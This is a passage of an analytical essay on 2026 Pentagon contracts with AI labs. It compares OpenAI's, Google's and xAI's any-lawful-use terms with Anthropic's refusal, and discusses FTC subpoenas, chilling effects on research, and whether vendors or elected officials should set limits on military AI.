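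One of those documents contains a Pentagon request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the clause appears in a contract version whose contents OpenAI seems to have accepted on February 6. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that statement. If OpenAI's account is right, it refused a Pentagon demand in private and suffered no known punishment. If the lawyer's first statement was right, OpenAI accepted the clause before the ultimatum to Anthropic. Neither account supports the idea that Anthropic's punishment made OpenAI accept the clause.

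### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

xAI had no known limit of this kind to give up. By February 23 it had agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, for all lawful purposes on classified systems. The Pentagon was already threatening Anthropic in public, but had not yet delivered the ultimatum. Counting xAI as a lab that abandoned its red lines would exaggerate the effect of the threats.

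Google did have red lines. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and became wary of defense work, according to Fortune (2026). It also promised not to use AI for certain kinds of surveillance or for technologies mainly intended to injure people. It reversed that policy in 2025, which was also before the threats to Anthropic.

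Google signed its classified agreement on April 27, 2026, two months after the posts, as an amendment to its existing contract (Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026)). The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". It describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as unintended uses, for which the system "should not be used" without "appropriate human oversight and control", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. The words "should not" make the clause closer to a recommendation than a prohibition. It can also be read to allow mass surveillance as long as a person oversees it.

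Google must also adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported that the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticized the agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

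The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 employees published a protest hours before news of the deal. This time management went ahead. Google's leaders had already shown a change of view by abandoning the weapons policy the year before, so the failed protest doesn't necessarily mean that they now feared the Pentagon more than their staff.

| Lab | Earlier limits | Pentagon terms in 2026 | When it loosened its limits |
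|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many, "25 pages" by Michael's account | No new agreement; two limits kept | From fall 2025, before the threats |
| OpenAI | General ban on military use | All lawful purposes, with limits tied largely to existing law; controls its safety software | 2024; classified terms added in February 2026 and tightened in March |
| Google | Ban on weapons and some surveillance | Any lawful purpose, with weakly worded limits; adjusts filters on request | 2025; classified terms signed in April 2026 |
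| xAI | None known | All lawful uses | Nothing known to loosen |

The Pentagon later announced classified-network deals with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* says that the other seven presumably accepted OpenAI's terms. That is doubtful, since Google's reported terms differ from OpenAI's. Signing a deal also doesn't show that a company dropped a red line. Oracle, for example, may have supplied computing and never had a policy on autonomous weapons.

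### Competition, agreement and the any-lawful-use rule

The Pentagon was bargaining openly for these terms and did not need to frighten the other labs to get them. Hegseth's January 9 memorandum gave officials 180 days to put any-lawful-use language into all AI contracts, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*. A lab that wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon would have had to accept the language or negotiate an exception by July 8, even if Hegseth had never threatened Anthropic.

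Michael told a podcast that he wanted to give the labs "all the same exact terms because I need redundancy", Fortune (2026) reported. Until xAI signed, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. If one model fails during an operation, a commander can switch to another more easily when the same rules apply to both.

Competition also explains the timing of OpenAI's deal. Anthropic's exclusion left an opening for OpenAI, and the Pentagon urgently needed a replacement. The immediate revenue was modest for companies of this size. A $200 million contract spread over two years is worth $100 million a year, about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February. But a lab that joins the military's classified work can expect larger contracts later.

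The threat to Anthropic created this opening, so competition and pressure were not separate causes. OpenAI might have taken longer, or held out for better terms, if the Pentagon had kept Claude. Yet OpenAI did not act like a frightened company. It publicly opposed Anthropic's designation, asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and tightened its surveillance clause after the posts. Still, one of its stated reasons for signing was to "de-escalate" the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs.

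Google is more likely to have acted out of fear. It signed after watching the Pentagon punish Anthropic for two months, and it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI had. It also promised to adjust its safety filters, which an any-lawful-use clause does not require on its face, because a vendor can permit a use in its contract and still leave its ordinary filters on. But the *New York Times* had reported before the ultimatum that Google was close to a classified deal, although a defense official disputed that Google was closer than OpenAI. And the Pentagon may have asked for the filter clause, as it apparently asked OpenAI for fewer refusals.

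Some executives may have signed because they agreed with the government. OpenAI wrote that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models", and Google said it was proud to support national security. Companies have reason to say such things to a customer, so their earlier policy changes are better evidence. OpenAI and Google relaxed their general bans before Anthropic was punished, so they were not reacting to that punishment, and the Pentagon was not known to be threatening any lab over such bans at the time. Commercial ambition or a change of view could explain their decisions.

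Comparing the limits a lab sets for different customers could help separate these explanations. If a lab drops its limits on surveillance for the Pentagon but keeps them for allied governments and private companies, it has probably yielded to one powerful buyer. If it drops them for everyone, a change in its own views is more likely. Neither pattern alone would distinguish fear of punishment from eagerness for a contract, so the internal messages from late February to April would still matter most.

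### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission, like the Pentagon, was putting pressure on the labs. In October 2026 CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the commission was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month Axios reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

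The investigation began in the summer, after the labs had agreed their classified terms, so it can't explain those terms. It covered both OpenAI, which had signed with the Pentagon, and Anthropic, which had not, so it is poor evidence that a lab was punished for a red line. It also suggests that accepting one agency's terms does not protect a lab from another agency.

Unlike the threat to contractors, subpoenas are legal demands on the labs themselves and do not depend on customers leaving. They might also push a lab under investigation over safety incidents to add safeguards, whereas the Pentagon wanted models that refuse less often. Anthropic has said the investigation could force changes in how it designs its models, but none of its known military terms has changed as a result.

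### Public debate and research

A lab can keep its red lines and still become more careful about what it says. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". For example, an engineer who finds that a model often mistakes civilians for soldiers might hesitate to publish the result if their employer sells that model to the Pentagon.

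The government's lawyers did little to ease that concern. Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. Counsel was reluctant to answer yes or no, to avoid ruling out an argument in a future case.

The brief, though, contains a warning but no measurements. Its signers were willing to oppose the government publicly, and employees too frightened to sign would not appear in it. Turner and the hundreds of Google employees who protested in April also spoke openly, although their complaint was against their employer. Researchers could look for a wider effect by comparing how often each lab's staff published on military misuse before and after February 2026, but a lab might also publish fewer papers because it had moved people to other work.

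Anthropic's tone may have changed. In an internal memo that leaked on March 4, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. Two days later, Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) argued that the company's latest public statement showed signs of duress. But people usually write more bluntly to colleagues than to a customer they are negotiating with. Anthropic also sued three days after that article, so any caution in its language did not extend to its actions.

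The labs' public positions changed less than their contracts did. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, still say they oppose mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The contracts differ in who decides whether a use crosses those lines and whether the lab can do anything about it. Counting public statements would miss this, because a lab can keep stating a red line after signing a contract that gives up its power to enforce it.

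### Whether vendors should set the limits

Some supporters of the Pentagon would welcome that outcome. They argue that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei or Altman. The Pentagon said it "will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, in a statement quoted in the Northern District of California's March ruling. Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, arguing that Boeing doesn't tell the military where it may fly a plane.

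Separate limits from every vendor could also make operations harder to plan. CDR Salamander, who served at the NATO-led headquarters in Kabul, compares them to the "national caveats" that allied governments placed on their troops in Afghanistan. He gives the example of a district where only 100 of the 2,500 soldiers could join a combat mission. A commander using three AI models with three sets of exceptions might find out mid-operation that one of them was unavailable.

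The aircraft comparison is a stronger argument against some of Anthropic's limits than others. Boeing does tell the Air Force how fast a plane can safely fly, and Anthropic is partly giving the same kind of warning when it argues that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Its objection to mass surveillance depends more on a judgment about what a democracy should permit, and the case for leaving that decision to elected officials is stronger. Amodei accepted part of that case when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A supplier can accept this and still decline to sell, as long as the government is free to buy elsewhere.

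It matters a great deal whether elected officials have actually set the limits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026). But Senator Ron Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed Americans' location and web-browsing data for years. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency said its lawyers had approved its purchases of location data. Officials can therefore promise to obey the law and still do what many people would call mass surveillance.

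In late April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing safeguards for military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" that would give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, wanted more openness about the labs' Pentagon contracts and better testing before the military deploys their models. If Congress wrote limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, an any-lawful-use clause would exclude the prohibited uses. The same limits would then apply to Claude and Grok, and a lab would not have to risk losing its other customers to defend those limits.
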